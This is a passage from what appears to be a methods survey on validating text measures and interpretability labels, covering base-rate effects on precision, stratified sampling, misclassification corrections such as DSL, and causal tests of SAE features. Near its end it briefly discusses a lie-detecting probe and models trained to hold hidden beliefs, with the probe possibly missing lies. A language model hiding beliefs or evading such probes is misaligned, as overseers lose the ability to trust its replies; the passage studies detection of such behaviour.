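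Social scientists have not settled on a standard set of tests. In *Beyond standardization*, Bernhard-Harrer, Ashour and colleagues (2025) reviewed 789 studies that used topic models, published between 2004 and early 2022, and found no standard practice and no movement toward one. Validation across the field is probably worse than the review shows, because it included only studies that used a word beginning with "valid" in connection with the topic model. Bernhard-Harrer and colleagues suspect that standard tests are a poor fit for topic models, which researchers use to explore texts without fixed expectations. They recommend more qualitative checks, such as careful reading, and detailed reports of what the researchers did.

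### The Syuzhet dispute and close reading

A dispute in literary studies shows why scholars need to check even plausible-looking scores against the text. In 2015 the literary scholar Matthew Jockers released Syuzhet, software that plots a novel's emotional ups and downs as a curve. It scored each sentence with a sentiment lexicon, used a Fourier transform to break the series of scores into waves, and kept only the slowest waves to produce a smooth curve. Jockers used the curves to argue that novels follow about six basic plot shapes.

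Annie Swafford, another digital humanities scholar, objected that the lexicon ignored negation, so "not happy" counted as positive, and that the software sometimes split sentences in the wrong places. Swafford also showed that the smoothing could produce rises and falls that weren't in the scores.

To illustrate the last problem, suppose every sentence in the first three quarters of a novel scores 0 and every sentence in the last quarter scores −1. A Fourier transform treats the series as if it repeated, so the end of the book runs into the beginning. If the filter keeps only the average and the two slowest waves, the smoothed curve begins and ends at about −0.57. It shows a hero recovering from early misery, although the opening is neutral, and it makes the ending look less bleak than it is. Jockers eventually accepted the criticism of the filter, and later versions of the package offer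 a different transform.

Better smoothing doesn't show whether the curve measures plot. A wedding scene full of happy words may be a disaster if the reader knows that the groom is a fraud. Coders who rate its sentences in isolation would call them happy, so they would agree with the software. A critic can catch this error through close reading, by interpreting in detail the passages where the curve changes direction and checking whether the story has a turning point there.

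Close reading can also mislead, because a scholar can usually find some passage that fits the curve. Cherry-picking is harder if the scholar chooses passages by a fixed rule before reading them, such as every turning point plus ten random pages. The same problem and remedy apply when a researcher illustrates a feature label with a few well-chosen texts.

### Features matched to human annotations

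Testing thousands of features on new human readers would be expensive, so some researchers reuse existing human annotations. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues did this for image models in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. Their method takes attributes that people have marked as present or absent in each image, such as a striped belly on a bird, and looks for the SAE features that match each attribute.

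Because SAEs often split a concept across features, the method can match several features to one attribute. It picks the feature that best fits the annotations, removes the cases that feature covers, and repeats this on the remaining cases until the combined F1 score stops improving. Suppose ten posts in a collection express regret. One feature is active on six of them and on no other posts, for an F1 score of 0.75. A second is active on three of the other four and on one unrelated post. Together they cover nine of the ten with one false positive, which raises the F1 score to 0.90.

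An SAE with more features is more likely to produce a match by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score that an untrained SAE of the same size gets with the same procedure.

They also test whether matched features respond to the attribute itself. A feature matched to "striped belly" might instead respond to a species that usually has one. To check this, they build pairs of images that differ in only one attribute, for example by changing a bird's belly from solid to striped. Features matched to the new attribute should switch on, and those matched to the old one should switch off. Klein used edited texts to test probes in the same way.

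Of the metrics examined, only the matching score and the test with edited images reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. The two scores tended to rise together across SAEs. However, larger SAEs often responded less accurately to the edits even though they matched the annotations better, so Klotz and colleagues recommend SAEs of moderate size. A researcher who looked only at agreement with the annotations would have chosen a larger one.

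The human judgments in this method cover only the attributes that annotators recorded. For regret, researchers could start with the posts that Balouchzahi and colleagues' annotators coded, and pairs in which someone rewrote a post to remove the regret. The researchers would learn which features match regret as the annotators' codebook defines it.

### Features as measures of social life

Social scientists have begun to use SAE features to measure what people write about. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They trained a 128-feature SAE on embeddings of the posts. GPT-4.1-mini proposed three labels for each feature, and the researchers kept the one with the highest F1 score. They then removed 42 features that were generic, rare or outside the study's focus.

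The study used the SAE to discover concepts and GPT-4.1-mini, rather than the features' activity, to measure how common each concept was. The model classified each post three times as fitting a label or not, and the study took the majority answer. Such a study needs to check the model's coding against human readers as much as it needs to check the match between feature and label.

Language models can label text well, but the wording of the prompt can change what they measure. Pita compares studies in which GPT-4 labeled comments for appeals to authority. When GPT-4 was asked about each moral theme separately, it found about 15% of the comments that human coders had marked. When it was given all the themes at once, it marked far too many comments, and only 13% to 19% of its labels were correct. Newer models may be more consistent than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, but taking the majority of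 three answers to the same prompt wouldn't reveal this kind of error in any model.

Dai and colleagues also compared their results with outside events. Posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support and about emotional attachment to it began to rise soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. To check that such turning points were stable, they resampled the posts 100 times and reported only those that appeared in at least half of the samples. The timing is external evidence that the labels track something real, but it is weaker evidence that the names are exact, since a broader rise in personal posts could have had the same timing.

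Dai and colleagues take the number of posts as a measure of what users consider worth posting about, rather than of how much they use ChatGPT. So when posts about programming became less common, they concluded that using ChatGPT for programming had become routine, not that it had declined.

One of their labels also changed meaning over time. Among 5,568 posts labeled as requests for help, the share asking how to use ChatGPT fell from 61% in January 2023 to 26% in November 2025, while the share complaining that it didn't work as expected grew from 17% to 32%. The label fits both kinds of post, so its accuracy could have stayed high throughout, and the change became visible only on a closer look at the posts.

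Other researchers validate features by what they predict. Movva and colleagues, as described by Peng and colleagues, search for features that predict how many people click on a headline. A correct prediction shows that a feature is related to clicks, but not that its label is right. One of their features is labeled "Protests or actions of dissent", and the headlines that activate it include "This May Be the Most Important Battle Of Our Times". Coders with a written definition of protest might well exclude that headline. If headlines like it attract most of the clicks, the feature's link to clicks reflects dramatic language more than protest.

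### Concepts without a human counterpart

All these comparisons use human concepts as the standard, but a model might organize text by distinctions that people never make. A feature could be consistent and important to the model and still fail every test against human readers. Klotz and colleagues define interpretability as agreement with concepts that people understand, so such a feature is uninterpretable by their definition.

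The objection is weaker for labels than for features. A label is a description in human language, and it is wrong if it doesn't predict when the feature is active, whatever the feature represents. In that case, researchers can leave the feature unnamed. The objection also matters little for most social science, because the concepts that Peng and colleagues want SAEs to discover can be familiar ones, such as surprise.

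Some features seem incomprehensible only because the people judging them lack the relevant expertise. A topic about spores and hyphae makes sense to a mycologist, which is why Hoyle and colleagues asked their annotators whether they knew the words. Similarly, a biologist is the right person to judge a feature in a model of protein structure.

Researchers can also test for a concept that has no name yet by showing people examples that do and don't activate a feature, then asking them to sort new ones. If people learn to sort them well, they have acquired the concept, even if nobody can put it into words. If they can't, the feature may be noise, a mixture of unrelated triggers, or a regularity people can't perceive. Human readers can't tell which, but changing the feature and observing the model's output can at least show whether the model depends on it.

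## From error rates to corrected conclusions

Once people have coded a sample of texts, researchers can calculate how often a measure's labels differ from theirs. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of texts with the concept that the measure flags. Specificity is the share of texts without the concept that it does not flag. These two rates don't show how many of the texts flagged in a whole corpus contain the concept, or how much the errors distort a comparison between groups.

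### Why balanced tests mislead about rare concepts

Many tests use equal numbers of texts with and without the concept, but most concepts are rare in ordinary text. Suppose a regret probe has sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, and one text in 1,000 expresses regret. Of 100,000 texts, 100 express regret, and the probe flags 90 of them. It also flags 10% of the other 99,900, or 9,990 texts. Only 90 of the 10,080 flagged texts express regret, a precision of 0.9%. On a balanced test, the probe's precision would be 90%.

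If π is the base rate, meaning the share of all texts that express the concept, then

precision = π · sensitivity / [π · sensitivity + (1 − π)(1 − specificity)]

When π is small, false alarms matter most. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defense that stops 90% of attacks when one in 1,000 interactions is an attack. Raising its specificity from 99% to 99.9% increases its precision from 8.3% to 47.4%.

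A balanced test can still show which of two probes is more precise, because at any base rate their ranking depends only on sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate. *HALLMARK* (2026) makes this point about tools that check citations. It also calculates that if 2% of citations are bad, about 24 of every 25 citations GPT-5.1 flags are false alarms. The best tool on a balanced test may therefore still be too imprecise to use.

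Scores for feature labels have the same weakness. Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 100,000 texts, and the correct label fits exactly those. A broader label that also fits 100 other texts is wrong for half the texts it fits. Its F1 score is 0.67, but its balanced accuracy is 0.9995. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) ran a similar test on units with known concepts. They randomly doubled the number of inputs that each label fit. The F1 score fell noticeably for 99.8% of units, but AUC did so for only 59% and balanced accuracy for 54%.

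Correlation passed the test when the inputs were a random sample. When half of the inputs came from the unit's strongest examples, as in many simulation tests, correlation fell noticeably for only 60% of units. Studies also use the term "recall" differently. Oikarinen and colleagues use the label to predict the unit's activity, so their "recall" is the share of active inputs that fit the label. Someone who uses the unit to detect the concept would call that share precision.

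### Sampling across activation levels

A random sample of posts would contain few regretful ones, while a sample of the feature's strongest examples can't show what the feature misses. Stratified sampling avoids both problems. Researchers divide the corpus into groups by activation strength, including a group where the feature is inactive, and read a random sample from each. They then weight each sampled text by the number of texts it represents in the corpus. Here is an invented example with a corpus of one million posts.

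| Feature activity | Posts in corpus | Posts read | Regretful posts found | Estimated regretful posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2,000 | 200 | 180 | 1,800 |
| Weak | 18,000 | 200 | 60 | 5,400 |
| None | 980,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 4,900 |

Each post read from the strong group represents 10 posts, each from the weak group 90, and each from the inactive group 980. The feature is active on 20,000 posts, of which an estimated 7,200 express regret, so its precision is 36%. The whole corpus contains an estimated 12,100 regretful posts, so its recall is 60%. Without these weights, precision would appear to be 60% and recall 98%. A stricter threshold that counts only strong activity would raise precision to 90% but lower recall to 15%.

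The standard error of the precision follows from

SE² = Σ Wₖ² · pₖ(1 − pₖ) / nₖ

where, for each active group k, W is its share of the active posts, p is the share of posts read that express regret, and n is the number read. This gives a standard error of 2.9 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 42%.

Recall is much less certain, because it depends on the five regretful posts among the 1,000 inactive ones. The exact 95% interval for 5 in 1,000 is 0.16% to 1.16%, so the feature could be missing between 1,600 and 11,400 regretful posts. Even if it catches exactly 7,200, recall could be anywhere from 39% to 82%. This uncertainty matters for SAEs, whose features can have very low recall. In the first-letter experiments of Chanin and colleagues, features had high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active features, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with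 many.

Reading inactive posts at random is a slow way to find the missed ones. A researcher could instead have a language model rate how likely each inactive post is to express regret, read more of the posts with high ratings, and weight each post by 1 divided by its chance of selection. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues report in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) that Pinterest has used this approach every day for over a year to estimate how often its users see content that violates its policies. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from another model, and is never zero. Because the weights correct for the unequal chances of selection, a poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

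In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) checked labels for neurons in image models. They sampled an image more often if it strongly activated the neuron and a second model, SigLIP, scored it as fitting the label. They needed about one-thirtieth as many images as random sampling required for the same accuracy. Checking one label cost $0.72, compared with about $600 for having crowd workers rate the whole dataset.

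The crowd workers were wrong about 13% of the time. At that rate, a concept present in 1% of images would get about 15 false positives for every true positive. The researchers therefore combined the ratings with SigLIP's own estimate for each image. This risks circularity, because the labels that scored best came from a method that also uses SigLIP, but those labels still scored best when every image had the same starting estimate.

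Coders' error rates can also depend on the share of positive cases they see. In the experiments of *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed fewer positives but raised more false alarms as that share increased. If coders read all the strongly active posts in one batch, they may wrongly label more of them as expressing regret. Mixing posts from the different groups at random keeps such a shift from being mistaken for a difference between the groups.

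### Correcting an estimated share

Researchers often want to know how common a concept is, and they can use a measure's error rates to correct its count. If θ is the true share of regretful posts, the share that a probe flags is

flagged = sensitivity · θ + (1 − specificity)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the probe flags 12% of posts and has sensitivity 0.8 and specificity 0.95. The corrected share is (0.12 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 9.3%. The probe would flag 5% of posts even in a forum with no regret. The formula subtracts this 5% and scales up the rest to account for the posts the probe misses. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978.

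*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates. If the corpus is very large and the error rates are estimated from 200 regretful and 200 other posts, the paper's variance formula gives the 9.3% a margin of error of about 3.7 points. Most of this comes from uncertainty in the specificity. Coding about 86 regretful and 314 other posts instead, as the paper's allocation rule recommends, lowers the margin to 3.1 points.

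But if people coded 400 random posts and ignored the probe, the margin would be only 2.9 points. Lee and colleagues found the same disadvantage when they tested seven language models as judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None of the models was accurate enough there for the correction to beat human votes alone. The correction is most useful when a measure is very accurate or when researchers can reuse its error rates on new corpora. Reuse requires the sensitivity and specificity to stay the same across corpora, though the true share may differ.

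The formula can also give impossible answers. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity on one dataset from only three labels, and three of the four corrected shares were negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small. For a measure with a balanced accuracy of 0.55, this value is 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in specificity can shift the corrected share by almost ten percentage points.

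### When errors depend on the variable under study

Correcting every group with the same error rates can make a false difference larger. Suppose 10% of posts express regret in both a gambling forum and a bereavement forum, and a probe has a sensitivity of 0.8 in each. Its specificity is 0.95 in the gambling forum but 0.85 in the bereavement forum, where it often flags sadness as regret. It flags 12.5% of gambling posts and 21.5% of bereavement posts. Correcting both shares with the average specificity of 0.9 gives 3.6% and 16.4%. This widens the gap from 9 percentage points to almost 13, although the true gap is zero.

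Estimating separate error rates for each forum would solve this problem. It is harder to solve in a regression with several variables, because the errors may depend on any of them.

*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) found such errors in Google's widely used Perspective toxicity classifier by comparing its labels with human labels for 448,000 comments on news sites. The classifier was 92% accurate, but it was more likely to wrongly label a comment as toxic if the writer mentioned their race or ethnicity. The correlation between these errors and such mentions was only 0.12.

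They then tested whether toxic comments got fewer likes, controlling for mentions of identity. The classifier's labels showed a small negative relationship that they could not detect with the human labels. In a second regression, they used toxicity as one of the variables to predict whether a comment mentioned identity, and the classifier's labels obscured a direct relationship between likes and such mentions.

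Random errors weaken the estimated relationship in a linear regression with one explanatory variable, but in other cases errors can reverse it. Many researchers assume that errors only weaken relationships, and so treat a significant result as safe. In one of TeBlunthuis and colleagues' simulations, a classifier with 74% accuracy and systematic errors gave a coefficient with the wrong sign. Two of the four correction methods they tested, including their own, recovered the right value by using human labels to model how the errors depended on the other variables.

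They also reviewed 48 studies from 2013 to 2021 that used machine learning to classify text. Of these, 85% reported measures such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its results for misclassification.

### Design-based supervised learning

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, introduced a correction that works however the machine's errors are distributed. Design-based supervised learning (DSL) combines machine labels for every document with expert labels for a random sample. For each document, it calculates a corrected outcome:

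Ỹ = ĝ + (R / π)(Y − ĝ)

Here ĝ is a prediction of the expert's label, based on the machine label and other information about the document. R is 1 if an expert labeled the document and 0 otherwise, Y is the expert's label, and π is now the probability that the document is selected for expert labeling. To avoid overfitting, the method splits the documents into groups and predicts each group's labels with a model trained on the other groups.

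Suppose experts label a random 5% of posts. A post with a prediction of 0.8 and no expert label keeps the value 0.8. If an expert reads the post and finds no regret (a label of 0), its value becomes 0.8 + 20 × (0 − 0.8) = −15.2. This value is not meaningful for a single post, but multiplying the correction by 20 also accounts for the errors on 19 posts that no expert read, so the average is correct. Researchers then use these corrected values, Ỹ, in place of the true labels in their regression.

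In the two-forum example, experts would find that the probe overstates regret by about 2.5 points among gambling posts and 11.5 points among bereavement posts. If ĝ is the probe's answer, DSL subtracts these amounts and gets about 10% for both forums. No one has to know in advance that sadness causes the errors.

The main assumption is that researchers know π for every document and that π is never zero. They can ensure this by drawing the sample themselves. Posts that someone happened to label earlier don't meet this assumption, and neither does a sample that leaves out every text on which a feature is inactive.

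Egami and colleagues showed in a simulation that with 90% accurate machine labels, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. They then used DSL to estimate category shares in 17 datasets, with 100 expert labels per dataset. The table gives three of the results. Coverage is the percentage of 95% intervals that contained the true share, and typical error is the root mean squared error in percentage points.

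| Task | Machine accuracy (%) | Coverage: machine only | Coverage: DSL | Typical error: machine only | Typical error: experts only | Typical error: DSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77.6 | 0.6 | 96.2 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70.3 | 67.2 | 94.0 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 56.6 | 0.0 | 94.8 | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

For emotion, estimates from the machine labels alone were closest to the truth on average, but their confidence intervals were far too narrow. For toxicity, the machine labels were so poor that DSL did barely better than the 100 expert labels alone. In a regression on 10,000 congressional bills, DSL's error was 14% lower than with expert labels alone, and 31% lower when the language model was given five examples.

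DSL's guarantees hold for large samples. *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023) notes that with 25 expert labels, coverage was above 86% on all 17 tasks, which could still be well short of 95%. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared DSL with a similar method, prediction-powered inference, and found a tradeoff between bias and variance. The better method may therefore depend on the data and the number of expert labels.

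DSL also treats the experts' labels as correct. Li and colleagues point out that such corrections assume the measurement is valid. If applied to the Cantonese incivility lexicon, DSL would estimate how many comments trained coders call uncivil, not how many the public would.

Recent guidance in the social sciences recommends these corrections. *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2025) concludes that economists can't base valid estimates on a language model's output alone. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) lists accounting for annotation errors as a step in a text study.

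### What interpretability studies have adopted

Interpretability researchers have begun to use weighted sampling, as in the study of image neurons, but they don't seem to have used DSL or similar corrections for features and probes. The closest examples are evaluations of language models. *AuAu* (2026), which tests models' answers for authoritarian leanings, applies the 1978 formula to a language model's grades of those answers. It also resamples the human-labeled data to account for uncertainty in the error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the same formula to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers raise similar points, and acknowledges that the formula assumes constant error rates.

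Stratified sampling would replace the claim that a feature "detects regret with 90% accuracy" with estimates for a particular corpus and threshold. In the invented example, 36% of the posts that activate the feature express regret (95% interval: 30% to 42%), and the feature is active on about 60% of regretful posts (39% to 82%). The feature is therefore a poor filter for finding regretful posts, and its recall is still uncertain.

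Claims about trends or group differences would also need expert labels from each period or group. In the study of r/ChatGPT by Dai and colleagues, for example, a topic could appear to grow only because GPT-4.1-mini's errors changed as the posts did. If experts coded a random sample from each year, DSL could correct for this.

The same applies when a developer uses a lie-detecting probe to compare two language models. If the probe flags 3% of one model's replies and 1% of the other's, the second model may lie less often, or the probe may miss more of its lies. Cooney's tests on models trained to hold hidden beliefs make the second explanation plausible. To tell the explanations apart, the developer would need to check random samples of both models' replies, including ones the probe didn't flag.

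## Testing whether the model uses the labeled concept

Expert coding can show how often a feature is active on regretful posts, but not whether the feature affects what the model writes. Lexicon builders never had to answer that second question, but people often read a feature label as a claim about how the model works. "The model has a regret feature" suggests that the model computes something about regret and that this affects its output. Researchers can test such a claim by changing the feature's value while the model runs.

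### A perfect detector with no effect

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that tracks a concept but that the model doesn't use. The example is a hypothetical neuron added to a layer of an ordinary language model. Its value is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. It has no outgoing connections, so the enlarged model produces exactly the same output as the original for every input. The label "gender of the subject" would pass detection and any comparison with human coders, but setting the neuron to 0 or 100 would not change the model's output.

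Sutter and colleagues point out that real models often contain directions much like these neurons, even though nobody adds them on purpose. For example, a direction may separate sentences by gender even when the model is choosing between "is" and "are", which doesn't depend on gender.

### Removing, amplifying and exchanging a feature

Suppose an SAE feature has the label "expressions of regret", and the model is completing the sentence "I crashed my sister's car and I feel". Researchers can remove, or ablate, the feature by encoding the model's activations with the SAE, setting the feature to zero, and decoding the result back into activations. They then let the model continue. If "guilty" becomes less likely, the feature contributed to the model's prediction of that word in this sentence.

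The SAE can cause damage of its own, because its reconstruction is never perfect. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, 80% when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations, and 78% when the researcher also removes the feature. A comparison with the unmodified model would blame the feature for a loss of 12 points, although removing it cost only two. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) avoids this by comparing each edit with a reconstruction that has no edit. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another solution, which adds the reconstruction error back:

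h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Here h holds the original activations, z the feature strengths, z′ the strengths after the edit, and D the features' directions. If z′ equals z, the activations don't change.

Removing a feature can also disrupt the model in ways unrelated to its label. "Guilty" may become less likely because the model has started to write nonsense. Researchers can check for this by removing other features that are active about as often and as strongly, and by measuring performance on tasks that shouldn't depend on regret.

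A removal that has no effect can also mislead, because if two features both carry information about regret, the model may need only one of them. *Many Are My Names* (2026) therefore uses steering, which adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations and can reveal an effect even when other features carry the same information. But steering can push activations outside the range that ordinary text produces. If steering makes the model write about guilt, this shows that the rest of the model can turn that direction into words about guilt, though it may not do so in normal use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that removal suggests a feature is necessary on the inputs tested, while steering suggests it is sufficient in a particular context.

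An exchange, also called an interchange intervention, replaces a feature's value on one input with its value on another. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* gives the example of a neuron labeled as representing years. The input is "The year after 2023 is", but the neuron is set to its value for "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. This test is stricter than removal because the model must produce a particular new answer, which general damage would rarely cause.

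Exchanges can still succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first is the inert gender neuron. The second is −0.5 for singular subjects and 0.5 for plural ones, and the model writes "are" whenever this second coordinate is positive. "The man next to the counter" is at (−1, −0.5) and "The woman next to the counter" is at (1, −0.5), so the model continues both with "is". A researcher exchanges their components along the direction (1, 1)/√2, which are −1.06 for the man and 0.35 for the woman. Giving the man's sentence the woman's value moves it to (0, 0.5), and the model writes "are". The subject's gender seems to control the verb, although it has no influence on the verb in the unedited model.

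Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. They found real cases in subject-verb agreement and two-digit addition, using software to search for a direction on which exchanges succeed. The risk is probably highest with such searches, because they favor any combination that gives the right output. In the example, exchanging the gender neuron alone would reveal the mistake, but in a real model nobody knows in advance how to split a direction into its parts.

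### The first causal tests of automatic labels

In 2023, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested the labels OpenAI had generated for neurons in GPT-2 XL. The researchers first checked the labels against the text that activates each neuron, using 300 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8. On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the test sentences that fit its label, and only 50% of the test sentences that activated it fit the label.

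The researchers then ran exchanges for labels about numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. Each concept had tasks that depend on it, such as naming the capital of Canada or changing "play" to "played". Within a layer, they ranked neurons by the scores of their labels for the concept. They exchanged the values of the top 1% of neurons, then the top 6%, and so on up to all of them, and counted how often the answer changed as predicted.

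Neurons chosen by label did about as well as neurons chosen at random. Choosing by labels about numbers worked better than chance, but far worse than simply picking the neurons whose activity most closely followed the relevant words. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by that measure accounted for 80% of the effect, so the layer contained neurons that mattered for these tasks, but choosing by label missed them.

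Single neurons may also have been the wrong thing to label. The researchers found no task in which exchanging just one neuron changed the answer as predicted. These results are therefore weak evidence about SAE features.

### Labels based on a feature's effects

Most labels describe the texts that activate a feature, so there is little reason to expect them to describe its effects. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active on sentences about business competition and promotes words about war. A label based on only one of these facts would be incomplete, but together they suggest that the feature helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

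They compared ordinary input-based labels with two kinds of output-based label. For the first, they multiplied the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn activations into token scores, then gave a language model the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. For the second, they amplified the feature on 32 random passages and listed the tokens whose scores changed most.

The researchers tested each label in two ways. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passed if average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, the model continued openings such as "I think" while the researchers amplified either the feature or one of two random others. GPT-4o mini then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

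Across 9,600 SAE features and 2,560 neurons from four models, input-based labels usually did better on the input test and output-based labels on the output test, with gaps of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Labels that combined all three sources generally did best on both tests. Success on the output test still reached only about 66% for features of the model's main stream of activations and 45% to 50% for features of individual components.

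Output-based labels do better on the output test partly because of its design. They summarize the tokens that a feature promotes, and texts written with the feature amplified tend to contain those tokens. The input test is lenient, since a label passes however small the difference in average activation. But the researchers also found differences when they read the two kinds of label. For 100 features whose labels had passed both tests, they judged 41% of the pairs similar and 13% unrelated. In 23%, the output-based label was a broader version of the other, and in another 23%, the two described different aspects that made sense together.

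Output-based labels can also help with features that no text in a collection activates, which input-based methods can't label. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output-based labels to write 1,600 prompts for each of 1,850 such features in Gemma 2 2B. They found at least one activating prompt for 62% of the features from the main stream of activations and 9% of those from individual components.

### Label scores and success at steering

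If features with good labels were also useful for steering, developers could use label scores to choose an SAE. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity, with detection accuracy as the label score.

To measure steering, they took 100 features per SAE and amplified each one while the model answered ten instructions. They used five instructions to choose the best of six strengths and the other five to measure the result. A language model judged from 0 to 2 how well each answer expressed the concept (C), followed the instruction (I) and read as fluent text (F), and the steering score was

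S = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer that mentions cake in every sentence but ignores the question gets 0, because a zero on any one criterion makes the whole score zero. This keeps researchers from mistaking a damaged model for a well-steered one.

Kendall's rank correlation between label scores and steering scores was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. Leaving ties aside, the SAE with the better labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if the scores were unrelated. The correlation was strongest among the SAEs with the fewest active features (0.54) and absent or slightly negative among those with the most. Because the study compared averages for whole SAEs, it doesn't show whether the best-labeled features within one SAE steer better than the rest.

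Wang and colleagues also selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's certainty about the next token. Compared with using features without selection, this raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen2.5 3B and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma 2 9B. The improvement is clear, but all of these scores are low on a scale that goes up to 2.

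After selection, the correlation between label scores and improvement was −0.07. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that interpretability matters even less for the best steering features. The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems because they measured improvement as a percentage of each SAE's original score. An SAE that steered badly at first can improve by a large percentage and still steer worse than the others.

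### One feature with many effects

People who steer models usually assume that a feature pushes the output the same way in every context. Hoang and colleagues tested this in July 2026 on three SAE designs for Gemma 2 2B. To find features involved in four tasks that depend on information in the prompt, they selected those active on at least 90% of the examples. They then checked that these features mattered by removing all of a task's features together and adding the reconstruction error back. For comparison, they removed 20 random sets of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly the features are active. The table shows the results for one design, TopK, on examples that the unedited model answered correctly.

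| Task | Features removed | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy with random sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the word that followed the same pattern earlier | 5 | 65.1 | 95.7 |
| Give the answer that the prompt assigns to certain words | 9 | 18.4 | 93.6 |
| Complete a rule about made-up categories | 22 | 47.1 | 95.7 |
| Translate a word | 14 | 72.9 | 98.2 |

Accuracy fell by 4.3 to 82.1 points across the 12 combinations of task and design, and each drop was larger than the average drop for the random sets. General damage to the model can't easily explain these results, though the test doesn't show that each feature in a set was needed.

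They then removed features one at a time in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the score of every token in the vocabulary changed. Of the 239 features, counted separately for each task and design, only three changed the scores in one consistent direction. Another three had effects confined to a few directions, 74 had diffuse effects, and 159 fit none of these patterns.

This is likely because copying "apple" and copying "car" require different outputs, even if the same feature helps with both. The label "promotes the word that came next last time" might be correct for such a feature, but a list of promoted tokens could not express it. Testing that label would require many prompts with different words to copy.

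Hoang and colleagues examined 10,632 features that help determine which country the model places a city in. About 19% had effects concentrated in a few directions, but only 25 features had a single consistent direction. Many features in both groups remained unclassified, and all the results come from one layer of one model. They still show that a feature can affect the output without giving reliable control over it.

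### Planted concepts with known answers

Interpretability researchers can run the same prompt as often as they like, change a single number and attribute any difference in the computation to that change, whereas a literary scholar can't ask a novelist to rewrite a chapter with one idea removed. Researchers can also produce as many controlled inputs as they need. For example, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) presents the same sentence in different languages, scripts and wordings to check whether a feature labeled for its content stays active.

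Researchers can build models whose correct explanation they already know. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes converting a small program into a network's weights, or training a network so that a chosen part has to carry a chosen variable. In *FIND*, an early benchmark of a similar kind by Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), language models described functions whose behavior was known. The descriptions captured a function's overall behavior but missed local details. For example, a description of a function that detects regret except in sentences about refunds might mention regret but leave out the exception.

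Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, used planted features to test a common way of judging SAEs. A small network compressed 32 known features into eight numbers, dropping ten of the features and representing the other 22 well. Bal trained SAEs on the compressed numbers and counted a planted feature as recovered if some SAE feature had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. By this standard, a good SAE and a deliberately poor one each recovered all 22.

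Bal then removed and amplified the matching SAE features. In the poor SAE, 17 of the 22 were never active when the planted feature was present, so removing them had no effect. In the good SAE, this was true of two. One of the matches that had no effect had a cosine similarity of 0.9998.

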